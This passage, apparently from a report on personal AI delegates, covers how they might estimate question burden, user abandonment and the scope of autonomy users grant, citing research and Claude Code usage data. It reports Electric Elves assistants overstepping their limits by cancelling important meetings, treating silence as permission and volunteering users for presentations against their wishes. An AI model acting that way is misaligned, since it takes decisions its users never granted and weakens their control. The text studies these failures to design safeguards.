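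*Balancing Awareness and Interruption* (Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, 2005) studies a simpler policy called bounded deferral, which reduces disruption by holding back a message for a limited time. A delegate that uses this policy also needs a plan for when the time runs out, such as interrupting the user or acting on its best guess.

*BusyBody* (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, 2004) let users train the interruption model themselves. Users chose how many times an hour the program could ask whether they were busy, and they could silence it for an hour, a day or until further notice. An earlier version offered three levels of busyness, but users found two easier to judge. Users could also say how long they had been busy or free, so one reply could cover a whole afternoon.

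After several weeks, the models of four Microsoft employees predicted their answers with accuracies of 87%, 85%, 71% and 70%. The two most accurate models had the most recorded cases (2,365 and 1,449, against 470 and 789), but four people with different jobs are too few to show that the extra cases caused the higher accuracy. The participants called the prompts "somewhat annoying". To help new users, Horvitz and colleagues developed a method for combining a ready-made model with a personal one, giving the personal model more weight as it accumulated cases. Kapoor and Horvitz later used a value-of-probing rule to decide when each prompt was worth the disruption.

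Michael Fleming and Robin Cohen studied programs that sometimes need a person's help, and they called the burden of being asked "bother". *A user modeling approach for reasoning about interaction sensitive to bother*, by Cohen, Jung and colleagues, extended the approach to hospital emergency rooms, where several agents may need decisions or answers from the same people. Someone with separate assistants for travel, email and shopping has a similar problem. If each assistant asks only two questions a day, the user still has six to answer, so the assistants need a shared record of recent requests.

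Rosenthal, Dey and Veloso (2011), in *Using Decision-Theoretic Experience Sampling to Build Personalized Mobile Phone Interruption Models*, trained phones to turn their volume on and off so that they wouldn't ring at embarrassing moments. Users differed in how much an interruption bothered them. Asking about volume preferences only when the question was expected to bother the user little led to fewer embarrassing interruptions and more accurate predictions in long-term use. The gain in accuracy is a little surprising, because a system that avoids busy moments collects fewer answers about them. It suggests that avoiding inconvenient moments needn't slow learning, at least for a setting as simple as phone volume.

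### Why a stated limit is only a starting point

Instead of modelling the user's tolerance for questions, the delegate could ask the user to set a limit at sign-up. That limit may be unreliable because, as Hui and Boutilier (2012) suggest in *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization*, people may value automated help differently once they have used it.

The study used a PowerPoint toolbar that suggested up to ten font styles for highlighting a phrase. A good suggestion saved several clicks, but the user had to scan the icons to find it. Thirteen people judged different versions of the toolbar from descriptions and screenshots. Another eight completed 20 highlighting tasks before each judgement. The two groups' average ratings differed significantly (p < 0.01), although only one of the 18 situations showed a significant difference by itself. The people who had used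 the toolbar generally valued its help more, but their sessions took two hours instead of 30 minutes, and they grew tired.

Hui and Boutilier then tried two shortcuts. In the first, nine people had a short training session before judging descriptions, and their ratings were generally lower than those of people who had no training. The researchers attributed this to the session being long enough to show the effort of scanning icons but too short to show the benefit. In the second, another eight people had the training and also made five hands-on comparisons. This took about an hour, and their ratings came close to those of the people who had done everything by hand.

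If the same holds for questions, the worst time to ask about a limit is after the first few days, when the user has answered questions but hasn't yet seen the answers put to use. A delegate should still accept a limit from the start, because users are entitled to decide how much attention they give it. After a month, it can offer to revise the limit and show examples of what the answers changed. The evidence for this is thin. The groups were small, the experiment was about a toolbar, and Hui and Boutilier say it can't prove that the hands-on ratings were closer to people's true preferences.

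### Estimating tolerance from what users do

A delegate can combine the user's limit with evidence from behaviour as follows.

1. Start with the average question cost for similar users, separately for contexts such as work, travel and evenings.
2. Let the user set a budget, such as three questions a week, and provide a way to mute questions.
3. Record how the user reacts to each question.
4. Update the estimated cost for that user in that context.
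5. Leave more time between questions when the estimated cost is high.

A budget limits how many questions the delegate can ask but doesn't determine which ones it should ask. Suppose four questions have net values of 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.08, and the user allows two this week. All four are worth asking, but the delegate should ask only the first two, because asking either of the others would displace a question worth at least 0.30. The budget is a maximum, so the delegate shouldn't fill it with questions that aren't worth asking.

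The difficult step is reading the reactions, because every signal of annoyance has an innocent explanation.

| Signal | If the user is annoyed | Otherwise | What helps to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped question | They saw it and ignored it | They never noticed it, or were in a meeting | Whether they opened it |
| Slow reply | They put off answering | They were busy, or gave it careful thought | Their usual delay at that hour |
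| Curt answer | They want the exchange to end | They were on a phone, or the question needed one word | Their usual style |
| "Just decide" | They have had too many questions | They don't care about this choice, or trust the delegate with it | Whether they say it on every topic |
| Muted prompts | They are fed up | They are presenting, or on holiday | Whether they turn prompts back on |

Mehrotra and Musolesi describe a classification by Daniel McFarlane and Kara Latorella that separates notifications people never notice from those they fail to interpret and those they deliberately dismiss. All three can look the same to the software. BusyBody treated an unanswered prompt as a sign that the person was busy if they were using the computer or talking at the time. It would therefore have labeled people busy when they ignored the prompt out of irritation, and trained its model on those wrong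 labels.

A prompt and polite reply is ambiguous too. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024), which studied shopping and short-video platforms, describes how users go from tolerance to fatigue and then leave. It suggests giving users a one-click way to object. A delegate could attach two buttons to each question, "No need to ask" and "Glad you asked". Pressing one should be optional because it takes some effort, but a single press is clearer than several slow replies.

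An example shows how an ambiguous signal should change the estimate. Suppose three quarters of users are tolerant, with a penalty of 0.15 per question, and the rest are easily annoyed, with a penalty of 0.60. The average penalty is 0.2625. Tolerant users skip 20% of questions that arrive in a quiet moment, and easily annoyed users skip 60%.

| What the user did | Chance that the user is easily annoyed | Estimated cost | Later uses needed at 0.05 each |
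|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 25% | 0.26 | 6 |
| Answered one question | 14% | 0.21 | 5 |
| Skipped one question | 50% | 0.38 | 8 |
| Skipped two questions | 75% | 0.49 | 10 |

During a meeting, both kinds of user might skip 90% of questions. A skip there is no evidence of which kind this user is, so the estimate should stay at 0.26. A delegate that ignores the context would raise the estimate to 0.38 and might drop several useful questions because of one staff meeting.

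The estimate must also reflect recent questions. Suppose each question adds 0.10 to the penalty for asking the next, and this increase halves every day. After three questions on Monday, a fourth carries a penalty of 0.45 on the same day, 0.30 on Tuesday and about 0.23 on Wednesday. If the flight is next month, the delegate should wait to ask. If the delegate has to book tonight, the answer must be worth more than 0.45. A weekly limit alone doesn't account for this, because it treats three questions in one morning like three spread over the week.

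### The user who leaves

The most expensive reaction to a question is to stop using the delegate, because the user then loses the benefit of all its later work. If a question adds a probability *h* that the user leaves, and the delegate's future service is worth *V* to them, the cost becomes:

**Question cost = effort, interruption, disclosure and loss of confidence + h × V**

With *h* = 0.01 and *V* = 20, a one-in-a-hundred risk adds 0.20 to the burden of asking the seat question, raising it from 0.15 to 0.35. The question then breaks even after 7 later flights instead of 3.

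A longer horizon doesn't always make such a question worth asking, because it increases what the user stands to lose as well as what the answer can add. Suppose the delegate will handle 200 tasks worth 0.1 each, which gives *V* = 20, and one task in ten is a flight. The seat answer adds 0.05 on each of the 20 flights, or 1.00 in total, and asking subtracts 0.35, for a net gain of 0.65. If the question also carried a 5% risk that the user would leave, the expected loss of service would be 1.00, turning the gain into a net loss of 0.35. More tasks would raise the answer's value and the expected loss of service equally, so the net loss would stay at 0.35 however long the delegate served the user.

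Johari and Schmit (2018) show in *Learning with Abandonment* that it can be a mistake to look for each user's limit by asking slightly more each week until the user reacts. In their model, a platform chooses a level of activity, such as the number of emails it sends. Higher levels bring more benefit, but each user has a hidden limit and leaves for good as soon as the platform exceeds it. The platform knows how limits vary across users but not any individual user's limit.

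They prove that the best policy is to choose one level and keep to it. A platform might plan to send two emails this week and three next week to anyone who stays. Users with a limit below two would leave whether the platform started with two or three. Under this plan, three is already the best level for everyone else, so the platform might as well start there, because a week at two reveals nothing that would change the decision.

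The best level maximises the benefit multiplied by the share of users who accept it. If limits are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the benefit is proportional to the level, the best level is 0.5, and half the users leave immediately. This would be a poor result for a personal delegate, whose purpose is to serve each user, though an email marketer might accept it. If a user's limit changes at random every time, the best policy is still constant but more cautious, because every step carries a new risk of losing the user. With future benefits discounted by 10% per step, Johari and Schmit's formula gives a level of 0.24.

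Real users often give a warning before they leave, for example by ignoring a notification. When Johari and Schmit added such warnings to their model, learning about the individual user became worthwhile. The best policy raises or lowers the level after each reaction, then stops changing it, usually before finding the user's exact limit. In one calculation, where a user who has been pushed too far leaves half the time, the policy never comes close to the limit of a user who would accept a level of 0.9. The policy starts cautiously when users are likely to leave and the long-term relationship is valuable, and more boldly when users seldom leave.

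A delegate with a mute button is closer to this version of the model, except that it should also ask questions less often as its model of the user improves, however many the user would tolerate.

### Why the risk of leaving has to come from many users

A delegate can't measure *h* from one user's record. Suppose a user has answered 30 questions and hasn't left. If each question carried a 10% risk of losing the user, this would happen about 4% of the time, so the record rules out risks much above 10% and little else. With *V* = 20, the loss from asking the seat question could still be anywhere from 0.15 to 2.15, so the break-even count could be anywhere from 3 to 43 flights. Lowering the upper bound on the risk to 1% would take about 300 questions without a departure. If the user does leave, the delegate learns something about *h*, but too late to use it for that user.

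Data from many users solves most of this problem. A thousand users who receive 30 questions each provide 30,000 observations. Some of them would leave anyway, so the provider should withhold a random half of the questions and compare departures. If 2% leave after a question and 1% leave when the delegate withholds one, a question adds 1 percentage point to the risk of leaving, give or take about 0.3 points. The delegate can start from this estimate and adjust it slightly for each user. If the estimate counts as much as 100 earlier questions, 30 more questions that the user stays through lower it from 1% to about 0.8%.

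The comparison should cover users who joined at about the same time. Impatient users leave early, so an average over long-standing users would understate the risk that questions drive a new user away.

Johari and Schmit also simulated learning across users, with 2,000 people arriving one after another. The most successful method found the exact limits of the first 110 people and then used a single level for everyone else, though it had the advantage of information about how much benefit each level brought. In practice, finding someone's exact limit means raising the level until they leave. A delegate's provider can instead learn from the prompts users mute and the budgets they voluntarily set, which are less precise signals but don't require deliberately driving anyone away.

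### Training agents to respect interaction preferences

Reinforcement learning can teach a language model to account for some of these burdens by rewarding it for interacting well with the user as well as for good results. Sun, Zhou and colleagues did this in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025), using simulated users who gave vague instructions for software and research tasks. Each user had one of 20 preferences about how the agent should interact, such as never asking questions or asking only at the beginning. The researchers left eight of the preferences out of training to test whether what the agent learned carried over to new ones.

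The agent earned a reward for completing the task, with these adjustments for its questions:

- It gained 0.05 if every question was easy, meaning that the user already had the answer in mind.
- It lost 0.1 for each question the user couldn't answer.
- It lost 0.5 for each question that would have made the user do extra work, such as inspecting code.
- It gained another 0.05 for following the user's stated preference, and lost points for violating it.

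The table shows results for finding the parts of a program that need changing. "Low effort" is the share of sessions that required little work from the user. A session did not count as low effort if the agent gave a wrong answer without asking, since the user would have to correct it. The last column covers only sessions where the agent asked something.

| Agent | Task score | Low effort | Followed preference |
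|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 36.6% | 13.0% |
| Original 36-billion-parameter model | 38.6 | 43.7% | 69.1% |
| Trained on task success only | 56.8 | 42.5% | 57.4% |
| Trained without the effort reward | 53.4 | 37.8% | 94.2% |
| Trained on all three rewards | 56.3 | 75.6% | 89.3% |

Training on task success alone made the model worse at following preferences. Training on the full set of rewards improved its conduct with almost no loss in task performance, and also taught it when to ask questions. It went from asking in 50% of programming tasks with vague instructions to asking in all of them, but still rarely asked when the instructions were precise. When trained without the effort reward, it asked more and more questions that users couldn't answer or that gave them extra work.

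Sun and colleagues then recruited 33 people with programming experience to work on 100 real software problems with the trained agent, the original model and GPT-5, in 300 sessions. The trained agent asked questions in 98% of its sessions, compared with 35% for the others. Participants judged the number of questions it asked "about right" 79% of the time, and often complained that the other two asked too few. They gave the trained agent an overall rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the original model, although the two solved almost the same share of problems (71% and 70%). GPT-5 solved 85% and was rated 3.79.

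These people accepted more questions than a cautious designer might expect, but they criticised the trained agent for asking generic or excessive questions, and for asking again when they had no more details to give. The trained agent asked more high-effort questions than the other agents, which Sun and colleagues attribute partly to a difference between simulated and real effort.

The study provides less evidence about tolerance over months. Participants were paid $5 per task, which gave them a reason to stay, and each session ended when the task did. A user who welcomes three questions about one software bug may not welcome three every morning. The rewards also concerned preferences that users had stated, whereas a delegate often has to infer preferences from signals like those above.

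### The risk of asking too little

A delegate that learns from its user's annoyance may learn to ask too few questions. The user's irritation is visible within minutes, while the benefit of an answer accumulates slowly over a year, and nobody sees the benefit of a question the delegate never asked. If the delegate estimates the burden of the seat question at 0.30 when it is really 0.15, it will stop asking about preferences it would use four, five or six times later, even though these are worth asking about. It then gets no more reactions that could correct the estimate.

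This is a good reason not to train a delegate to minimise complaints, but a weaker objection to including annoyance in the penalty for a question, because the delegate still weighs that penalty against everything the answer will improve. Mistakes also annoy users. Suppose a wrong booking adds a 5% chance that the user leaves, a question adds 1%, and the answer has a 30% chance of preventing a wrong booking. Asking then avoids a 1.5% risk of losing the user and adds a 1% risk, so the user is slightly more likely to stay. With *V* = 20, this lowers the penalty for the seat question from 0.15 to 0.05.

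The delegate can make this comparison only if it records both kinds of reaction. When a user corrects a mistake, the delegate can offer "You should have asked me" as a one-click reply and lower the estimated burden of similar questions each time the user chooses it. *V* must also measure the service's value to the user. If a provider used its own subscription revenue instead, the delegate would avoid any question that might prompt a cancellation, including questions the user would have been glad to answer.

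## Learning how much autonomy a user grants

A delegate can predict its user's choices well, and know that questions barely bother them, without knowing whether it may act alone. Suppose a user has approved every household bill the delegate has presented and always replies within a minute. The same approvals could come from a user who is happy for the delegate to pay the next bill without asking, or from one who looks at each bill to keep track of the bank balance and would be alarmed if money left the account without their knowledge.

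The delegate therefore also has to learn the user's scope of autonomy, meaning the kinds of action the user lets it take without asking. This is separate from what the user would choose and from how much a question bothers them.

| What the delegate estimates | In the case of bills | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The user's choice | Would they approve this bill? | Approvals, refusals and edits |
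| The question cost | How much does the request bother them? | Skipped questions, complaints and muted prompts |
| The scope of autonomy | May the delegate pay without asking? | Grants, limits and revocations |

A delegate that treats a user's approvals as permission to act without asking will pay bills the user wanted to see. If it treats annoyance as permission, it may start paying bills because the user ignored a prompt during a meeting. Some users who want to see every bill would accept a notice after payment, while others want the chance to refuse, and the delegate can only find out which a user prefers by asking.

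### What 18 approvals show

If the delegate starts by treating every approval rate as equally likely, then after *n* approvals in a row the probability that the user approves the next request is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). After 18 straight approvals, this is 19/20, or 95%.

The calculation assumes that the user read all 18 requests. If they approved half without reading them, only the other nine are evidence of what they want, and the probability that they would approve the next request after reading it is 10/11, or about 91%. The delegate can't detect this by checking how well it predicts the user's clicks. If the user also approves half of future requests without reading them, the chance that the next click is an approval is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 91%, which is still about 95%.

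Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often approve commands without reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". Claude Code can ask for permission before it runs a command, and users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding session in which one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it.

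If only 13.6% of the 18 approvals were informative, the delegate would effectively have about 2.4 approvals, and its forecast would fall to 78%. This is a rough illustration, because some testers may have read the command without recognising the danger, and people working on a test project have less to lose than people paying their own bills. Anthropic also used the study to support a change to its product.

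The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A delegate should therefore give less weight to the eighteenth approval in an hour than to one given on a day with few requests. The weight should also depend on what the user was asked to approve. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but a user who often rejects them is evidently reading some of them, so their approval of a plan is better evidence than another approval of a routine permission request.

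The user gave all 18 approvals in response to "Shall I pay this?" and has never said whether the delegate should stop asking. None of these forecasts (95%, 91% or 78%) therefore estimates the probability that the user no longer wants to be asked.

### Widening the scope by agreement

A delegate can learn the scope of autonomy in five steps.

1. **Divide actions by kind, stakes and reversibility.** "Payments" is too broad a category, because a user may feel differently about a $40 phone bill and a $4,000 deposit to a builder.
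2. **Begin with explicit grants.** At sign-up, the delegate names a few common kinds of action and asks which it may handle alone. It asks before doing anything else that affects the outside world.
3. **Record approvals, refusals, edits and revocations separately.** An edit is especially informative because it shows that the user read the request. A revocation ends the permission, but the user may have approved of everything the delegate did with it.
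4. **Propose a wider scope when the evidence supports it.** A good proposal is specific: "You've approved your last 18 phone and electricity bills unchanged. Shall I pay bills under $100 from these two companies and tell you afterwards?"
5. **Let the user confirm, limit or withdraw the grant.** The user might agree for electricity only, or lower the limit to $60. A withdrawal should take effect immediately, without the user having to give a reason.

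The starting scope might look like this:

| Action | If it goes wrong | Starting scope |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply to a message | The user deletes the draft | Act alone |
| Reorder coffee | The user has too much coffee | Act and report, if the user agreed at sign-up |
| Accept an invitation | Withdrawing may offend the host | Ask first |
| Pay someone for the first time | The money may be gone | Ask first, every time |

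If the user rejects a proposal, the delegate should not raise the matter again until circumstances change. Repeated proposals would wear the user down. Suppose a user wants to keep seeing every bill but has a 10% chance of agreeing by mistake each time the delegate proposes to stop asking. After ten proposals, the chance that they have agreed at least once is 65%. A delegate that keeps retrying after refusals and remembers every agreement will gain permissions its user never meant to give.

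### Thresholds and timed handovers

Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, described a simple way for users to control an agent's autonomy in *Agents that reduce work and information overload* (1994). Her agents learn by watching the user and calculate their confidence in each prediction. The user sets two confidence thresholds, called "tell-me" and "do-it". The agent acts alone if its confidence is above the "do-it" threshold. It suggests an action and waits for confirmation if its confidence is between the two, and makes no suggestion if its confidence is below the "tell-me" threshold.

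The thresholds let the user influence how sure the delegate must be, but the right level depends on the stakes. If *C* is the burden of a question and *L* is the harm from a mistake, the delegate does better to act alone when its confidence is above 1 − *C* / *L*. With *C* = 0.15 and *L* = 1, the threshold is 85%, which the delegate reaches after five straight approvals. With *L* = 10, the threshold is 98.5%, which takes 65 straight approvals, or 130 if the user reads only half the requests. Approvals are therefore a very slow way to justify acting alone on anything important, while a user who wants to hand over the task can say so in one reply.

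Confidence thresholds are also a poor way to express a user's wish to be asked. A user who wants to be asked about every payment has to set the "do-it" threshold so high that the agent can never reach it. Storing "always ask about payments" as a rule that applies at any confidence level would be clearer.

Agents in the Electric Elves project at the University of Southern California made a separate estimate of whether the user wanted to be asked. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) describe the project in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, a 2002 article posted online later. Each researcher in their group had an assistant called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered its user to give presentations. Whenever a decision came up, the first version of Friday recorded about a dozen facts about the situation, then asked the user what to do and whether it should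 make such decisions alone in future. From these answers it learned two decision trees (sets of branching rules), one to predict the user's choice and the other to predict whether Friday should make the decision itself.

Early tests were promising, but when the second tree indicated that the user should decide, Friday waited for a reply however long it took, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a rule that Friday would act alone after five minutes without an answer. Once the system was running around the clock, it made some serious mistakes:

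- One Friday cancelled its user's meeting with the division director after generalising too broadly from earlier examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the five minutes had run out.
- A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- A fourth volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give, after both overgeneralising and running out of time.

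Because of the time limit, Friday treated a user's silence as permission, even for decisions it had learned to leave to the user. The trees also did not account for how much harm a wrong decision would do, so a few examples from minor meetings could lead Friday to cancel an important one.

In the redesigned system, Friday plans a sequence of handovers, which the researchers call a transfer-of-control strategy. For example, it might ask the user, postpone the meeting if no answer comes, ask again and finally decide for itself. To compare strategies, Friday estimates how good each party's decision would be, how soon the user is likely to reply, how the delay would affect other people and how disruptive postponing the meeting would be. It then uses a Markov decision process, a standard method for planning under uncertainty, to find the best strategy for the current situation.

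The researchers estimated that users replied in about five minutes at their desks and about an hour on a handheld device. Suppose the user's decision is worth 4 units more than Friday's, and waiting colleagues lose 0.1 units a minute.

- If the user is at a desk, waiting loses 0.5 on average, so Friday should wait for the answer.
- If the user has only a handheld device, waiting loses 6, which is more than the user's better decision is worth.
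- If Friday can postpone the meeting by an hour at a cost of 2, there is a 63% chance of a reply within that hour. This is worth 0.63 × 4 − 2 = 0.5 more than acting at once, so Friday should postpone.

Scerri and colleagues report that the new version made thousands of sensible decisions over several months. But some users still wanted to make certain decisions themselves, whatever the result of the calculation, so the researchers added safety constraints. These let users forbid an action or require Friday to hand over control in particular circumstances. A personal delegate needs both a planning method to find the best way to reach a decision and constraints that record what the user has and hasn't permitted. It should also be able to buy time, as Friday could, when the user hasn't answered a request about something it has no permission to do.

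### Learning a level of autonomy from feedback

Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, replace the choice between asking and acting with four levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, a person does the task. At the second, the system proposes an action and needs approval. At the third, it acts under supervision and the person can override it. At the highest, it acts unsupervised.

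The system learns how likely the person is to approve, disapprove or override in each situation, and uses these probabilities to estimate the total penalty for working at each level of autonomy. For a delegate, supervised action could mean placing an order and notifying the user in time to cancel it. Suppose the penalties to the user are 0.15 for an approval request, 0.03 for a notice, 1 for cancelling an unwanted order, and 4 for an unwanted order that nobody catches.

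| Chance that the user would object | Ask first | Act with notice | Act silently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | **0.15** | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 0.15 | **0.08** | 0.20 |
| 0.5% | 0.15 | 0.035 | **0.02** |

With these costs, the delegate should ask if the chance of an objection is above 12%, act silently if it is below 1%, and send a notice in between. Notices are useful only if the user reads them in time to cancel.

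Under a rule called gated exploration, the system needs a person's permission before it tries a level of autonomy that is currently off limits. Basich and colleagues also recommend tighter initial limits where failures would do more harm.

The reuse formula gives the value of asking for such permission. If the delegate expects 40 more coffee orders and there is a 5% chance that the user would object to each, acting with notice saves 0.07 per order. With a 60% chance that the user agrees and a penalty of 0.20 for making the proposal, the proposal is worth 0.6 × 40 × 0.07 − 0.20 = 1.48. By the same formula, proposing a change isn't worthwhile for something the user orders once a year.

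Basich and colleagues tested the method on a simulated delivery robot that had to cross roads and open doors on a campus. In the first run, it asked for approval for 45.8% of its actions and took 41.7% unsupervised. After 150 runs of the same delivery, it took 87.5% unsupervised, left the rest to a person and no longer asked for approval. It needed about 275 pieces of feedback to find the best level of autonomy for nearly every situation it still met, or about 375 for varied deliveries across the whole campus. That is a lot for one user to provide, although the robot collected it as it worked and most of it came early.

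The mathematical guarantee requires that the user's feedback is consistent and eventually settles into a pattern, that the system keeps encountering every situation, and that it can reach the best level of autonomy through steps the user would permit. Consistent users can still appear inconsistent if the system doesn't record what their decisions depend on. Basich and colleagues give the example of a robot that can push doors but not pull them. If it can't tell push doors from pull doors, correct approvals and refusals look random, and it settles on a low level of autonomy. A delegate could have the same problem with a user who approves restaurant bookings only when a particular colleague isn't coming.

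Inattentive users cause the opposite problem. If a user approves everything without reading, the delegate learns that they almost never object and asks for permission to act alone. The user may approve that request without reading it too. Gated exploration therefore protects only users who pay attention to the request. A request for more autonomy should look different from a routine prompt, and the delegate should make it when the user isn't busy.

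Basich and colleagues define competence as the most efficient level of autonomy given how the person actually responds. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) notes that this depends on both the system's technical ability and the person's view of the system. A skilled delegate whose user keeps overriding it has low competence in this sense. To gain more autonomy, it may have to show the user what it can do, while leaving the decision to them.

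### Predicting permission decisions

Smartphones provided an early test of whether software can predict which permissions a user would grant. An app may request a phone's location or contacts many times a day, so phones commonly ask the user on first use and apply that answer to every later request. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) studied 131 people who used modified Android software for an average of 32 days each. Occasionally, the phone asked whether they would have allowed an app's recent access to their data. Participants wanted to block 60% of the requests they were asked about.

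Users' answers when an app first requested a permission matched their later answers 84% of the time. Many of the errors came from changes in context, since someone who lets an app use their location for a map may not want it used in the background for advertising. The researchers trained a classifier on each user's earlier decisions, the circumstances of the request and habits such as how they locked their screen. The system applied the classifier's prediction when its confidence was high and otherwise asked the user. The article gives the system's accuracy as 95% in one place and 96.8% in another, so the error rate fell from 16% to about 3% or 5%, with fewer interruptions.

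Wijesekera and colleagues calculate that leaving 10% of these phones' permission decisions to the user, as an earlier system did, would produce a prompt every three minutes. A personal delegate makes far fewer decisions that need permission, so it can ask about a larger share of them without overwhelming the user.

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied similar decisions for agents built on language models. In the study, 205 people in the United States trained an imaginary personal assistant by deciding whether it could share their data with various tools. Participants could choose "always share" or "never share", or they could allow or refuse a single request and ask the assistant to check again next time. The study therefore recorded whether people chose to share their data separately from whether they wanted to be asked again.

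| Tool | Always share | Share, but ask next time | Don't share, but ask next time | Never share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Music | 68.3% | 30.2% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Travel booking | 32.6% | 45.4% | 9.6% | 12.5% |
| Cloud drive, for travel | 17.8% | 56.3% | 9.6% | 16.4% |
| Banking | 24.8% | 50.6% | 11.3% | 13.2% |

About three quarters of the banking answers allowed the assistant to share the data, but two thirds of those also told it to ask next time. This is direct evidence that users can approve a request and still want to be asked again, although the scenarios were imaginary and participants never received the prompts they requested. The difference between music and banking also supports keeping separate permissions for separate kinds of action. Even within travel, participants were less willing to give standing permission for the cloud drive, which held documents such as passport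 scans.

Wu and colleagues then built a predictor that combined each participant's earlier decisions with those of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% of the time on the 25.9% of requests where it was most confident. Without any history of the person's decisions, its accuracy was 66.9%, slightly lower than approving every request would have achieved, since 69% of the decisions in the data were approvals. Examples from one to four tasks raised its accuracy to 77.7%. The full predictor allowed 15.2% of the requests that people had refused.

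The researchers trained and tested the predictor only on "always share" and "never share", which made up 44.5% of answers when averaged over all the tools. This left out every request to be asked again, so the 85.1% accuracy applies only to choices that people were willing to settle permanently. A predictor for a personal delegate should use all four answers and predict separately whether the user would agree and whether they want to be asked.

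### What usage logs can't show about intent

Studies that predict what users will permit usually last days or use imaginary scenarios, whereas usage logs show how people change their settings over hundreds of sessions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code, which at the time asked for approval of each action by default.

| Behaviour | Newer users | Experienced users |
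|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which every action is approved automatically | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic suggests that users move from approving each of an agent's steps to watching it work and intervening when necessary. This makes sense, because a user who approves each action can object at the prompt, while one who has turned prompts off has to interrupt the agent.

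The logs don't show why users turned the prompts off. Some may have come to trust the agent, and others may have grown tired of clicking or only recently found the setting. Anthropic notes that the default pushes new users towards approvals, so part of the change may come from users switching to what they already preferred. Comparing users by experience also leaves out anyone who gave up early, and people who dislike the agent acting without approval may be less likely to reach 750 sessions.

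Interruptions are equally ambiguous, so a delegate that treated every one as a withdrawal of permission would misread many of them. Anthropic had its own model classify a sample of 500,000 interruptions. The most common reason (32%) was to provide missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

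How to interpret the logs also depends on the product's default settings. In August 2026, Anthropic began starting new sessions on its individual and team plans in "auto mode", where a classifier blocks risky actions and lets the rest proceed without a prompt. Users who had chosen another default could keep it. For everyone else, a session without prompts may now reflect the company's choice rather than a decision by the user.

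When a user turns off approvals, a delegate can ask one question to learn why: "Is that because you trust me with these, because I ask too often, or just for today?" The first answer is evidence that the user is granting more autonomy, and the second is mainly evidence that the user finds the questions a burden. The third is a temporary grant, which should expire that night.

### Explicit and inferred grants

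The strongest argument for explicit grants is that permission is the user's to give, and a prediction of what they would permit cannot replace their decision. A user who has said "pay my electricity bill" knows what they have delegated and can revoke it. If the delegate infers that permission instead, the user may find out only when a payment goes wrong. An explicit rule can also protect a preference that a record of approvals would not show, such as wanting to see every payment.

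A delegate can ask before its most serious actions without tiring the user much. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface appeared irreversible. At that rate, a delegate that asked before every irreversible action would ask eight times per thousand actions. Nearly half of the agents' actions were in software engineering, so the irreversible share may be higher for a delegate that sends messages and spends money.

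One argument for inferring permissions is that people manage explicit ones badly. Almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of the rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. Some of these users probably meant only to stop prompts about a particular script. Inference can also adapt to context, and in the smartphone study it matched people's wishes much better than their own first answers did. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the auto-mode classifier blocked 89% of them, while the testers refused 13.6%.

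That last comparison supports inferring what is dangerous, where most users would agree on the right answer. It provides little evidence about inferring what a user permits, because an ordinary electricity bill isn't dangerous, and no general standard can settle whether a particular person wants to see it.

If the delegate wrongly infers that it should ask, the user loses the 0.15 of an unnecessary question. If it wrongly infers that it may act, the user can lose the payment and their confidence in the delegate. It is therefore reasonable for the delegate to narrow its scope immediately by inference but to need the user's agreement to widen it. After three refusals in a row, it could start asking about coffee again, but after 18 approvals it would only propose to stop asking. Claude Code's auto mode narrows its scope in a similar way, returning to manual approvals after three blocked actions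 in a row or 20 in a session if the agent can't make progress.

Asking the user to approve every trivial action would bring back the fatigue, so the user could give general permission at the start for actions that are cheap and easy to undo. The delegate would then infer which actions qualify and report what it did.

The delegate also has to infer what an explicit grant covers, because the user can't foresee every circumstance. Suppose the user has told the delegate to pay the electricity bill, which is usually about $80, and a bill arrives for $310. The instruction literally covers this bill, but the user was probably thinking of ordinary ones. The delegate should ask whether to pay it and, in the same message, whether the user wants to set a limit.

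## Why early misreadings persist and how to correct them

A $310 electricity bill is unusual enough to make the delegate ask, but many errors in a user model produce nothing so noticeable. In the earlier example of recurring invitations, suppose the user would accept 40% of them. There is then a 40% chance that the first reply is "accept". If it is, the delegate puts the chance of acceptance at two thirds. A delegate that uses one-step lookahead then stops asking, because no single further reply could change its choice. It accepts every later invitation and is wrong 60% of the time, whereas declining them all would be wrong 40% of the time, a difference of 10 errors over 50 invitations. The user attends some of these events reluctantly, withdraws from others and never complains, so the delegate's estimate stays at two thirds.

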